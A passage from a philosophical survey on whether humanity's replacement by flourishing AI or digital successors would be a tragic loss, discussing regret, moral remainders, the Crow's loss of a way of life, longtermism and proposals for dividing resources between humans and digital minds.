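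That difference shows a weakness in using a theory of what each person is to decide who belongs to humanity. If we are minds, so are the benevolent aliens in Williams's story, but nobody would say that humanity had survived if only they were left. Sauchelli assumes that "humanity" and "us" refer to the same beings, so an AI of the same kind as us would seem to belong to humanity. But it would also need some connection with the rest of us. An upload has one, because its memories and character come from a particular human. An AI that had grown up in a human family would have another. An AI that a company had secretly built to trade shares might have neither, even if it were conscious.

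Sauchelli doubts that present AIs could be part of humanity, mainly because the kind of consciousness that characterises us may not be possible in digital systems. Even if they aren't, they might still deserve moral consideration, as many animals do.

### Heirs who would carry on humanity's value

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have proposed artificial successors for a different purpose. Erler (2024) writes in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that they regard human extinction as a tragedy, not an ideal, and want people to prepare AI successors as insurance in case runaway climate change or a pandemic kills everyone. These successors would preserve much of what makes human life valuable. They would not compete with humans for land or energy, so the plan avoids the choice in the two-futures case.

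Erler's first worry is that the money might do more good if people spent it on avoiding extinction, including by AI. The insurance might also fail if the threat were a hostile superintelligence, which could stop anyone from creating the successors. A friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors could presumably have protected us. Erler accepts, however, that we can't be sure of avoiding every catastrophe, and that having no plan for the worst could be irresponsible.

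The plan's value depends on how much the successors' world would be worth. To use invented figures, suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and a given sum could either reduce it to 9% or provide a 50% chance of having successors ready if humanity went extinct. Spending the money on prevention would add a 1% chance of a human future, while spending it on successors would add a 5% chance of a successor future. The second option is better only if the successors' future is worth more than a fifth as much as the human one, which shows why Erler concentrates on whether the successors would be conscious.

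Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that the successors could be psychologically continuous with us without being conscious. Erler thinks this sounds strange but isn't incoherent. Philosophers usually define psychological continuity as a chain of connections between mental states, such as beliefs and memories. If those states depend only on how a system processes information, an unconscious machine could have them, and a person could survive human extinction by becoming such a machine. Surviving this way might even be good for the person, if knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires are good without any experience of them.

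Erler doubts that such a life would be worth much. Few of us would want extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even to finish a great novel, if no one, including us, would ever consciously read it. Erler also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and culture with no conscious being to notice.

Unconscious machines might fail to preserve humanity even if humanity is identified with its values, the meaning that seemed most favourable to them. On Scheffler's account, valuing something includes being liable to feel emotions about it. If emotions require consciousness, the machines could store a complete record of what humans valued, and act on it, without valuing anything themselves.

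Conscious heirs with our better qualities would be much more valuable, and Erler suggests reading the proposal as a case for developing them. If the people who made up humanity could themselves survive as conscious AIs, Erler would call humanity's extinction "benign". This would work as insurance only if someone recorded their minds before the catastrophe.

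## Whether a better future can still be a tragic loss

Someone could agree that our successors would not be a continuation of humanity and that their future would be better than ours, and still think the end of humanity would be a tragedy. These views are consistent, because a gain can outweigh a loss without making up for it. If you pay £10 for a book that you would rather have than the money, you have no reason to mourn the £10. If surgeons amputate your hand to save your life, the operation is well worth it, but you still have reason to mourn the hand. A loss is tragic rather than ordinary when it is serious, even the best choice involves it, and the gain doesn't make up for it.

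Foster goes further in *On letting go*, a paper about climate change. He says that nothing compensates for a genuinely tragic loss, and that it is a mistake to look for a solution to one or to weigh it against gains. In the classical sense he prefers, tragedy must also come from weaknesses that are part of someone's strengths. Replacement could fit that pattern if people's inventiveness and wish to improve the world led them to end their own kind. But the amputation shows that an irreparable loss can still belong in a calculation of gains and losses, since the patient can grieve for the hand and be sure the surgeons were right.

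### What a right choice can leave behind

Bernard Williams gave the best-known account of what remains after a right choice. In "Ethical Consistency", an essay in *Problems of the Self*, he compares conflicts between beliefs with conflicts between desires. Suppose a man believes that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and is a Conservative. If he learns that no one who became a minister then was a Conservative, at least one of his beliefs will weaken, and once he decides that a belief is false, he no longer holds it. But learning that we can't satisfy both of two desires doesn't weaken either of them, and the one we don't act on can come back later as a wish for something similar or, if there is no substitute, as regret.

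Williams thinks moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you have to drive a stranger to hospital, you have done the right thing, but you still owe your friend an explanation. Philosophers call this leftover obligation a moral remainder.

Many philosophers have denied that two real obligations can conflict. If you ought to meet your friend and ought to drive the stranger, they reason, then you ought to do both. You can't do both, and nobody is obliged to do the impossible, so one of the obligations was not real. Williams rejects the step from two separate obligations to a single obligation to do both.

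Williams's main example is Agamemnon, whose fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigeneia. Williams thinks Agamemnon does something wrong whichever he chooses, and has reason to regret it. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, objects that even if a defeated reason is still a reason, we need to know why anyone should regret not acting on it.

The objection is fair because we often ignore defeated reasons without regret. Someone who turns down a dull job with a short commute needn't feel bad about losing the short commute. The missing step may be that regret is called for only when the defeated reason comes from a person with a claim on us, such as the friend, or from something worth caring about for its own sake, such as the hand.

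In the two-futures case, it is hard to find anyone with a claim, except perhaps earlier generations who expected others to carry on their work. If the better future still leaves something to regret, it is more likely to be the loss of humanity itself than an unmet obligation to anyone.

### Whether regret needs more than one kind of value

An impartialist might reply that there is nothing to regret if the successors have more of the only thing that matters. Suppose you can give Ben 10 units of pleasure or Carol 5, and you choose Ben. Michael Stocker argued that you can rationally regret a choice like this only if more than one kind of value is involved. His argument, as summarised by a contributor to BEARS, an online review that held a symposium on the question in 1996, is that if both goods are of the same kind, the greater one lacks nothing that the lesser one has, so there is nothing to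 regret.

Hurka (1996) argues instead that we can rationally regret a lesser good as long as it is a separate instance of the same kind. Carol's 5 units qualify because they are not part of Ben's 10. The same holds for pleasures at different times, or pleasures that feel different, such as eating bagels and discussing philosophy. Hurka bases this on the general view that we should divide our attitudes between goods in proportion to their value, wanting both if neither exists and being pleased about both if they do. So when we have chosen the greater good, we should be pleased about it and feel proportionate regret about the other.

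McIntyre (1996) doubts that regret is just one more favourable attitude to share out in this way. She also thinks it would be a kind of error to regret giving up the outcome that was better for Carol, because doing so ignores what we know about Ben. Hurka replies that anyone who regrets giving up a little knowledge for a lot of pleasure ignores the pleasure in the same way, so McIntyre's argument would count equally against explanations that use several kinds of value. Hooker (1996) thinks Hurka has settled the matter.

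Stocker (1996) accepts that it can be rational to regret Carol's loss, but says this is because Ben and Carol each matter separately, which already means there is more than one value. It would be silly to regret seeing the film *Fargo* at one cinema when you could have had the same pleasure at another. Someone who cared only about total pleasure should find it just as silly to regret the choice between Ben and Carol. Hurka replies that a theory has a single value if it gives a single explanation of why good things are good, and that such a theory can still treat Carol's pleasure as a distinct thing to want.

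They disagree mainly about what to call a kind of value, and both think the regret can be rational. So on Hurka's view, even someone who values only welfare could rationally regret the loss of the human future. But this regret is not what a defender of humanity wants, because its strength depends on how much welfare is lost. Someone who chose the successor future would regret the missing 8 × 10^13 units of human welfare less than a tenth as strongly as they welcomed the successors' 9 × 10^14. If they had chosen the human future instead, they ought to regret the loss of the successors more than eleven times as strongly as they welcomed the humans.

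Adding more kinds of value doesn't solve this problem. Human traditions may have a value that successors' happiness lacks, but the successors' own traditions might have a value that ours lack, and those traditions would never exist if humans stayed. Cohen thought we should be sorry to lose a particular valuable thing, even when we are right to replace it, because it exists and is worth cherishing, not because it belongs to a special kind.

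Someone can lament humanity's replacement without wishing to undo it. A widow who has remarried and had children may still grieve for her first husband, even though she would not give up her children to have him back. People who lived happily among humanity's successors could grieve for humanity in the same way.

### What the Crow lost

The Crow, a people of the western United States, went through something like the loss of a whole form of life. They lived by hunting buffalo and fought rival tribes for their hunting grounds until, near the end of the nineteenth century, they came under pressure to give this up and move to a reservation. Their chief, Plenty Coups, said many years later that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "After this nothing happened." The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear built his book *Radical Hope* (2006) around those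 words. In an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear says he doesn't know what Plenty Coups really meant, but he asked what the chief might have meant if he was trying to say something true.

Charles Taylor explains Lear's answer in The New York Review of Books. A Crow warrior won honour by "counting coups", for instance by planting a stick in front of the enemy to mark a line that he would defend to the death. On the reservation, a warrior could still have planted a stick in the ground, but with no war and no territory to mark, it would not have counted as a coup. Lear compares two reasons why someone might be unable to order a buffalo burger. The last buffalo may be dead, or there may no longer be any restaurants, in which case nothing anyone says could be an order.

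Taylor thinks people in modern societies find this hard to imagine because their lives have many separate parts. A violinist who could never perform again might still be a good parent or an active member of a church. The parts of Crow life were much more closely connected. Girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits, people prayed mainly for success in war, and a father's task was to hand on a warrior's skills. After the change, one Crow woman said she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

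The Crow survived, so counting people would not reveal this loss, and measuring welfare might not reveal all of it. Reservation life was often miserable, but even if it had made everyone healthier and happier, the standards for living well as a Crow would still have stopped applying. Lear calls this the loss of a point of view.

Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, argues that Lear conflates two situations. If you lose someone you love, your old life becomes impossible, but you can still long for it. If you fall out of love, you may no longer understand what you saw in the person, and having them back would be embarrassing. Successors might likewise understand human ambitions that they could not share, or they might find them incomprehensible. In the second case nobody would miss human life, so the loss would be less painful but more complete.

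The Crow's story is an imperfect parallel to the two-futures case. Their story is terrible largely because others imposed the change on them, but we have assumed that nobody forces the last humans to do anything. The Crow also had to go on living after their standards had failed, whereas the last humans could live by human standards until they died. A gradual transformation might be closer to the Crow's story, as might a world in which humans lived beside successors so capable that human discoveries no longer counted as discoveries.

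Some of what the Crow lost was recoverable. As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream foretelling that the Crow's way of life would end but that they could survive by learning from others, as the chickadee does. Lear calls Plenty Coups's attitude radical hope, because he hoped for a good future that he did not yet have the concepts to describe. He led his people into farming, encouraged the young to go to university, and took delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep large territories. The Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought cooperation with the government dishonourable, and Lear declines to say which man was right.

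About a century later, Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at Chicago's Field Museum, after a year of arguments over how to present it. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her that she had counted coups that day. Lear says Plenty Coups could never have imagined this use of the idea. It was possible because some people still thought of the warriors as their ancestors. Our successors might likewise find new uses for our ideas if they had inherited human culture, but probably not if they merely had our books in an archive.

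### Goods that need beings like us

Nicholas Agar thinks some human goods could not survive a radical change even if our descendants remembered everything about us. He holds that experiences and ways of living that one species is right to value may have no value for another, a view he calls species relativism. Bronstein (2010), reviewing Agar's *Humanity's End*, gives the example of chimpanzees, our near relatives, who enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair, which few humans do. On Agar's view, the loss of our species would be a tragedy even if posthumans took its place.

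Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, relies on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between internal and external goods, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) explains. A chess player can win prize money, which is external to the game, but the good of working out an endgame exists only in playing. Greater abilities usually bring more external goods. Agar argues that they can also destroy internal ones, so 100 extra IQ points might improve your life while 500 might make it worse.

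His example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could assess 200 million positions a second. A person with that ability on a brain chip could play Deep Blue on equal terms but would lose what Kasparov had in developing his talent over many years. The review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that players with such chips might still need ingenuity, and that people who found our hardest problems boring could look for harder ones.

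That reply shows that enhanced people could have challenges of their own, but not that they could have ours. A mind that sees the solution at once can't experience searching for it, just as adults can't enjoy hide-and-seek quite as small children do. Most adults don't think this makes growing up a tragedy, but when children grow up, there are other children who still play the game. If enhanced people replaced us, nobody would be left to experience our kind of challenges.

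It is also hard to know whose opinion to trust about such changes. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, another of Agar's examples, aliens take over people, who keep their memories but lose their capacity for love, and who tell everyone how much better life is now. Their satisfaction hardly shows that they have lost nothing. But the same review points out that segregationists in the American South also felt that a change threatened their deepest values, so people's horror at a change before it happens is also poor evidence that it would be a loss.

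Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that all humans share a rich set of values. If they do, he suggests, those values may include dissatisfaction with human limits. He adds that people often choose experiences that will change their values, such as having a child or joining the army. But someone who wants to be a doctor can see what doctors are like, whereas nobody has met a radically enhanced person. Blackford takes this as a reason to move in small steps rather than to stay as we are.

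Species relativism, if true, would be a problem for the impartial case. We compared the two futures by giving humans a welfare of 80 and successors 90 on a single scale. If what is good for successors has no value by human standards, and what is good for humans has none by successors' standards, there may be no such scale. Without one, the calculation favouring the successors fails, but so would any calculation favouring the humans. Agar could say that humans should use human standards, which is close to saying that they should take their own side.

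### Handfield's conflict between generations

In *A good exit*, Handfield describes a tragic conflict that can arise even if humanity has no successors. He points out that humanity can't last for ever, because the stars will eventually go out, so the alternative to extinction is extinction later.

Whenever humanity ends, some generation will be the last. Its members will have no one to carry on what they care about, so their work will lose some of its value. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) concludes that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter exactly when humanity ends. He thinks our reasons for wanting successors are good, but local and personal, like an ordinary couple's reasons for wanting children.

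This argument covers only the misfortune of being last. If we count one person from each generation, and each has a welfare of 80 except the last, who has 60, then five generations total 380 and six total 460. The last person has 20 less than the others in both histories, but the longer history contains an extra good life. An impersonal observer who values good lives can therefore still prefer the longer history. Cholbi argues against Lenman that people with an impersonal outlook have at least as much reason as anyone to hope that humanity continues.

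Handfield agrees that extra good lives are a reason to continue, but notes that the lives may not be good. He represents the welfare of generation *i* as

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

where *n* is the number of generations there will ever be. The private goods *p*ᵢ are those that a generation produces and enjoys itself, and the shared goods *s*ᵢ(*n*) are those it gets from later generations continuing its projects. Either can be negative.

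Suppose conditions are getting steadily worse. Three possible generations have private goods of 60, −30 and −40 per person, and each gains 20 in shared goods if another generation follows it.

| Last generation | Welfare of first | Welfare of second | Welfare of third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | – | – | 60 |
| Second | 80 | −30 | – | 50 |
| Third | 80 | −10 | −40 | 30 |

The first and second generations each gain 20 by having children, but the total falls each time. If the second generation had stopped, the third would not have existed, so nobody in it would have been better off. The interests of particular people therefore always seem to favour carrying on. Handfield calls these reasons partial because they matter most to the generation that has to decide, while the impartial reasons favour stopping.

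A few bad generations are not enough to produce this conflict, because later ones might recover and make the suffering worthwhile. Handfield therefore thinks we should keep an open mind about continuing the species even after a nuclear war or severe climate change. But if humanity lasts long enough, recovery will eventually become impossible. If creating people with wretched lives harms them, we might then have a duty to end the species, since it is usually wrong to harm innocent people for our own benefit.

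Handfield considers other reasons for lasting longer and finds them too weak to change this. He sees no reason to prefer a long human history with a population the size of Swindon's to a short one with a population the size of New York's, if the same number of people have equally good lives in both. He thinks great achievements are a reason to continue only while we might surpass them. Hurka has suggested that Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last fights, and a long decline might similarly make human history worse. Cohen's conservatism gives a reason to keep existing human practices, but Handfield thinks the suffering of later generations would eventually outweigh it.

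Handfield's argument assumes that it is better for people to exist if all their lives are good enough, and better for them not to exist if all their lives are bad enough. The conflict depends only on the second assumption. There would be no impartial reason to stop if populations of different people were never better or worse than one another. A negative utilitarian would accept the second assumption but reject the first, and would say that it has always been time to stop.

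Handfield's argument also assumes that it can be worse for us if our work comes to nothing, even if we never find out. On the less common view that only experiences make a life go well, nothing that happens after we die can affect our welfare, and extinction would harm the last generation only through the distress of expecting it. A false belief that others would follow them would then be as good for them as a true one.

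Handfield leaves aside successors who inherit human culture, but his model can include them. If they carried on our projects, they would supply the shared goods, and the last humans would lose little. The conflict returns if successors would have excellent lives but care nothing for what we have done. We would then have impartial reasons to create them and partial reasons not to. Handfield discusses a human version, in which later people live well but have a culture we would hate. He finds it unlikely because cultures rarely change so sharply between generations. But designed successors could differ from us as sharply as their designers liked, so the conflict could arise long before the stars went out, while human lives were still going well.

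### The impartial reply

An impartialist can first reply that the calculation already includes much of this loss. *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (Masny 2025) lists reasons that philosophers have given for preventing extinction, including people's despair at knowing that it all ends with them. Despair lowers welfare, and so may the failure of a life's work. In the two-futures case, we assumed that the last humans would be no worse off than if they had had children, so other gains must offset any welfare they lose in these ways. Counting those losses as a tragedy as well would count them twice.

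Masny's list also includes the loss of cultural artefacts that may be worth preserving for their own sake, which a total of welfare leaves out. Handfield tests how much such a loss matters by imagining that a meteorite will kill everyone, but that the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive for some years afterwards if one person first received a painful kick in the shins. He finds it very hard to believe that saving the paintings would justify even that. But paintings that nobody will ever see are a weak example, because someone who values a language or a craft values people speaking or practising it, and Handfield's test doesn't measure that value.

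Defenders of humanity can also deny that compensating the last humans makes up for the loss of humanity. If your neighbours cut down an ancient oak and paid you enough to make you as happy as before, the tree would still be gone. This reply succeeds only if humanity has value of its own, so it can't persuade anyone who thinks only welfare has value.

The impartialist may accept that regret would be right, but say that feeling it is different from having a reason to choose otherwise. Hurka says that regret can be rational in the sense that it suits its object, as admiration suits courage. The amputee's grief is fitting in this sense, but it doesn't show that the operation was a mistake. If the surgeons took the value of the hand into account, the grief isn't an extra consideration that they overlooked.

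But fitting regret can't be entirely separate from reasons. If there is no reason to keep something, it is hard to see why anyone should regret losing it. So an impartialist who thinks we should regret the end of humanity has accepted that there is a pro tanto reason to prevent it, and can only argue that the successors' welfare outweighs that reason. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that on most plausible consequentialist views, large enough gains for the present generation could outweigh even the loss of a long and happy human future. To make up for the 8 × 10^13 units of the human future, though, 10 billion people would each have to gain 8,000 units, as much as a hundred good human lives.

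The impartialist's strongest reply is that refusing to create the successors would also be a loss, although nobody would mourn it. People mourn the books that burned in the library of Alexandria, but seldom the books that were never written because their would-be authors never learned to read, even though those might have been better. If we judge losses by how many people grieve for them, we will always favour what has existed over what might have existed.

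The comparison is limited because the people who never learned to read existed and were worse off for it, whereas successors who never exist are not deprived of anything. Cohen and Nebel would say that this is why we lament the destruction of a valuable thing and not the absence of a possible one. On the total view this difference doesn't matter, and a future without the successors is worse by 8.2 × 10^14 units whether or not anyone minds. The dispute about tragedy therefore depends on whether existing things have a special claim on us. Neither the lack of mourners nor the grief of people who are attached to humanity can settle that question.

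### Whether the sense of tragedy should change what people do

Calling a loss tragic doesn't establish how large it is. Parents may cry when a child leaves home and hardly react to news of a famine, even though they know the famine is worse. The feeling that the end of humanity would be tragic is some evidence that humanity is worth keeping, but we still need an argument about how much welfare it would be right to give up to keep it. If the successors had only a small advantage in welfare, the loss might be reason enough to keep humanity. If their advantage were as large as in our example, the best available outcome could still involve a tragic loss.

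Seeing replacement as a tragic loss more clearly affects how people would go about it. People who regard it as an ordinary improvement have no reason to look for another way once they calculate that it would be better overall. People who see it as a tragic loss have reason to check whether it is necessary, to delay it while waiting does little harm, and to stop if circumstances change. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon falls into a frenzy once he has decided to sacrifice his daughter, and can then dare anything. If the wind had changed before the sacrifice, a father who still saw her death as terrible would have stopped, but Agamemnon might not have noticed the change.

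People who kept the loss in mind would not tell the last humans to be glad, or treat their grief as a failure to understand the arithmetic. They would also try to leave successors who knew human languages and cared about what people had tried to do, since the Crow could give an old idea a new use only because they still thought of it as their own.

The sense of tragedy could also lead people to make a serious mistake. Handfield warns that the last generations will feel their reasons for carrying on so strongly that they may fail to see when it would be better to stop. In the worked example, the second generation could truthfully say that its hopes would die with it, and would then have children whose lives were worse than its own.

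## Whether both aims can be satisfied together

Defenders of a human-centred future and people who care impartially about welfare agree that it would be terrible for humanity to die out and leave nobody behind, provided future lives would be good. If later lives would be wretched, as in Handfield's example, those who care impartially could favour extinction.

### Agreement about extinction

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue from impartial concern that our neglect of the very long-run future is a serious mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner reaches similar practical conclusions from conservative premises in *Burkean Longtermism*, named after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and people not yet born. Aschenbrenner thinks we should care about the distant future because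 of what we have inherited and will pass on, not because people matter equally whenever they live.

Aschenbrenner trusts long-lasting institutions more than theories, because later generations have rejected so many earlier convictions. He suggests that a medieval longtermist might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity with violence. He would therefore rather guard against wars, plagues and tyranny, which have always threatened people, than try to steer the far future. In practice, this means trying to prevent pandemics and the use of weapons of mass destruction, which many impartial longtermists also recommend.

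The two sides agree less about replacement. Aschenbrenner worries that falling birth rates threaten the partnership between generations. In our successor future, the last humans would end their part in that partnership altogether. By contrast, *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, defines extinction as the human population falling to zero without a morally valuable successor, so the successor future would not count as extinction.

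Suppose a charity could reduce either the risk of an asteroid killing everyone by one percentage point, or the risk of humanity peacefully dwindling among flourishing successors by two points. Someone who cares only about keeping humanity going should choose the second, while a total utilitarian who accepts our figures should choose the first and would oppose the second even if it were free.

### Dividing the resources

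Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the two sides could avoid most of this conflict by sharing. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that are far better at turning resources into welfare, and giving digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. They think that from an ordinary human point of view it might also be at least 90% as desirable as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. For example, if the future economy were a million times the size of today's, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's entire output.

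The two-futures example is less favourable to sharing if resources are fixed. Suppose they can support either 10 billion humans or 100 billion successors in each century. Keeping all 10 billion humans leaves nothing for successors, and total welfare is 8.9% of what it would be in the successor future. Keeping 1 billion humans would use a tenth of the resources, and total welfare would be about 91% of the successor future's.

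Now suppose there are a hundred times as many resources, enough for 1 trillion humans or 10 trillion successors in each century. The original 10 billion humans need only 1% of those resources.

| Who gets the resources | Humans per century | Successors per century | Total welfare over 100 centuries | Share of the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successors get everything | 0 | 10 trillion | 9.00 × 10^16 | 100% |
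| Humans get 1% | 10 billion | 9.9 trillion | 8.92 × 10^16 | 99.1% |
| Each gets half | 500 billion | 5 trillion | 4.90 × 10^16 | 54% |
| Humans get everything | 1 trillion | 0 | 8.0 × 10^15 | 8.9% |

Keeping the 10 billion humans reduces the total by only about 0.9%, provided the human population stays at that level. If it grew by 1% a year, it would need all the resources in less than 500 years, so the compromise would have to limit the number of humans as well as the number of successors.

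### Who could accept the compromise

Until economic growth provides the extra resources, the two sides face the original choice. If the economy grew by 5% a year, a hundredfold increase would take about 94 years. Humans could keep everything until then, and the successors would lose about one century in a hundred. But the growth might depend on digital workers, in which case humans would have to share their resources before there was plenty for everyone.

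Some people want a human-centred future, not just human survival. If humans had 1% of the resources, they would make up about one in a thousand of the world's persons, and equal voting rights would give them almost no control over it. The Crow kept large territories but still lost the way of life that had given their actions meaning. A human reserve in a successor civilisation could be rich, safe and free and still not be a human-centred future. Economic growth can't solve this problem, because two groups can't both have the deciding vote, even if everyone has more energy.

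How seriously the two aims conflict depends on why someone wants a human-centred future. People who love particular languages and traditions could have nearly everything they want in a small part of a large civilisation, but that would not satisfy people who think humans should decide what happens to the whole universe.

Impartialists can also object that the 0.9% loss is still 8.2 × 10^14 units of welfare, exactly the gap between the original two futures. Growth has made the loss a smaller fraction of the total without reducing it. Someone who thought it wrong to give up that much welfare to keep 10 billion humans in the first case should think it wrong in the second.

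A strict maximiser could still have good reason to compromise, because refusing is risky. Suppose that holding out would end with either successors or humans getting everything. On the figures in the table, holding out has a higher expected total than compromising only if the successors' chance of winning is above 99%. If losing meant a war that killed everyone, the chance would have to be higher still. Shulman and Bostrom likewise recommend the compromise partly to avoid conflict and partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality.

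### Whether value rises in proportion to resources

MacAskill's (2025) series *Better Futures*, which includes *No Easy Eutopia*, is about how good the future will be if humanity survives. An important question for the series is whether the best achievable outcome keeps improving in proportion to the resources available. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call linear views, it does. Our civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views even a perfect society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible.

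Many people find the consequences of linear views fanatical. On these views, a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a utopia confined to our solar system. An alternative view is that value has a ceiling. Suppose the first 9 × 10^14 units of welfare achieve half of all possible value, and each further 9 × 10^14 achieves half of what remains. With a hundred times the original resources, the successors would be so close to the ceiling that giving 1% to humans would make almost no difference, so an impartialist with this view could gladly accept the compromise.

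Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a ceiling helps as much as it seems to. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, anything we do makes only a small difference to the total. A curve that levels off is almost straight over such a small change, so the view becomes linear in practice. If the ceiling instead applies to the difference humanity makes, much depends on how we count bad things. If we add up goods and bads separately, each with its own limit, then once the goods are near their limit, extra good lives can't make up for even a small proportion of terrible ones.

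MacAskill has since proposed another reason why value might not rise in proportion to resources. In his draft of the theory, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), he observes that most theories of population ethics recommend filling the universe with copies of whatever life produces the most welfare for the resources it uses. He considers a world of varied, excellent lives better than a world of identical lives, even if the identical lives are slightly happier. He pictures all possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and a small area around it, but the more light a point already has, the less each similar experience adds.

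On this view, supporting 10 billion humans might add more value than using the same resources to make still more copies of a successor. But the added value comes from the kinds of experience humans have, and successors could also provide these if some of them fell in love and grieved much as we do. MacAskill also proposes that each additional similar experience adds almost its full value until there are a great many of them. If so, an impartialist would have little reason to keep humans for the sake of variety until the successors were very numerous.

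### Whether the two sides could bargain

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people with different values can often do well by trading. A millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them with a small share of the world's wealth, because the owners would rather have the money. Similarly, people with ordinary ideas of a good life might take the Milky Way and let total utilitarians have every other galaxy, which would give each side a future close to the best it could imagine.

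Human-centred and impartial views are well suited to such a trade in some respects. People attached to human history would much rather have the Earth than a distant planet, while a total utilitarian is indifferent between them. People alive now also want some benefits during their own lifetimes, and someone who gives equal weight to welfare at all times could agree to provide those first.

Trade works much less well between two linear views. Someone who wants as many humans as possible loses something every time a successor gets resources that could have supported a human. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both value worship but disagree about which god deserves it. Although they seem to have a lot in common, they might find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with each other. For the same reason, a human expansionist and a total utilitarian who both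 want every galaxy have little to offer each other.

People who are easy to satisfy now may also become harder to satisfy. Once everyone has all the comforts they can use, some may start to want galaxies as collector's items, or as many shrines to themselves as possible. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach before people become very rich.

Sometimes both sides can get what they want from the same resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could agree to create beings with plenty of both. A similar compromise would be to create very happy successors who carry on human languages, sciences and traditions. This would satisfy people who care about human culture, but not those who insist on human bodies. It might also mean less welfare, if the happiest possible successors would have no interest in human culture.

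Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. With digital minds, a ruthless group could threaten to create enormous suffering using few resources. Even if people rarely carried out such threats, the harm could outweigh much of what both sides gained from trade. Shulman and Bostrom think any agreement should include measures against the mass production of suffering, even if they leave humans somewhat worse off.

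### Keeping the agreement

The successors can't take part in a bargain made before they exist. Once they exist, they may ask why a small minority should keep resources that could support far more of them. Shulman and Bostrom consider this a harder problem than describing a future that suits both sides.

Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any special arrangement by whether we would accept it among humans in similar circumstances. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births or require parents to set aside money for each child. If people could copy themselves, they might have to share one vote among all the copies. Similar rules for digital minds need not be discriminatory, because they would be based on what these minds could do rather than what they were made of. Shulman and Bostrom also compare humans to other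 minorities that societies protect at considerable expense, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

The comparison with disabled people is the most useful, because societies support disabled people, including those who need expensive care, as a matter of right and not because others enjoy having them around. The comparison could justify keeping humans alive and comfortable, but not giving them control over everyone else as a privileged minority.

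Designing most digital minds to support the arrangement could make it last. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would be objectionable in itself, since many people would object to engineering children's genes to give them particular attitudes. Parents teach children to respect their elders, but a child can grow up and disagree. If designers made disagreement impossible, the digital minds' support would be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair to them.

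### Group prioritarianism

The philosopher Frank Hong tries to show that even someone who cares only about welfare should not give everything to super-beneficiaries, although the total view, the average view and ordinary prioritarianism all favour doing so. Hong's group prioritarianism applies prioritarian reasoning to groups. The more welfare a group has in total, the less an extra unit of welfare for that group adds to the value of the world. If humans have a total welfare of *W*ₕ and successors have *W*ₛ, the value of the outcome is

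*g*(*W*ₕ) + *g*(*W*ₛ)

where *g* rises more slowly as welfare increases. A utility monster would therefore have a strong claim to the first resources and a weaker claim to each further amount. At some point, the next unit would do more good if it went to humans, even though the monster would gain more welfare from it.

The best division of resources depends on *g*. If *g* is the square root and successors are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, humans get about 0.1%. If successors are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get about 0.01%, the share that Shulman and Bostrom suggested. In our example, successors produce 11.25 times as much welfare from the same resources, so humans would get about 8.2%, enough for about 820 million people in each century. If *g* is a logarithm, each group gets half, however efficient the successors are.

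Hong supports the idea with cases that don't involve artificial minds. Suppose we could either save a dwindling population of 100 polar bears, each with a welfare of 5, or build a mall that would give 1,000 people one extra unit each. The mall would produce twice as much welfare, but many people would save the bears. Hong thinks fairness to groups can explain this without giving biodiversity a value of its own.

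The main objection is that the results depend on how we divide individuals into groups. If everyone is in one group, the theory becomes the total view, and if each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. With the logarithm, humans get half of all resources if there is one kind of successor, but only 1% if there are 99 kinds. If we instead count humans as 100 peoples and successors as one group, the successors get less than 1%.

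Hong suggests that the groups that matter are those in which membership helps explain large differences in welfare, as being human or a super-beneficiary would. He adds that we should settle hard cases partly by which distributions seem right. Relying on such judgments is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it weakens the theory as an argument for keeping humanity. Someone who doubts that humans deserve a share as a group will also doubt that humanity is one of the groups that matter.

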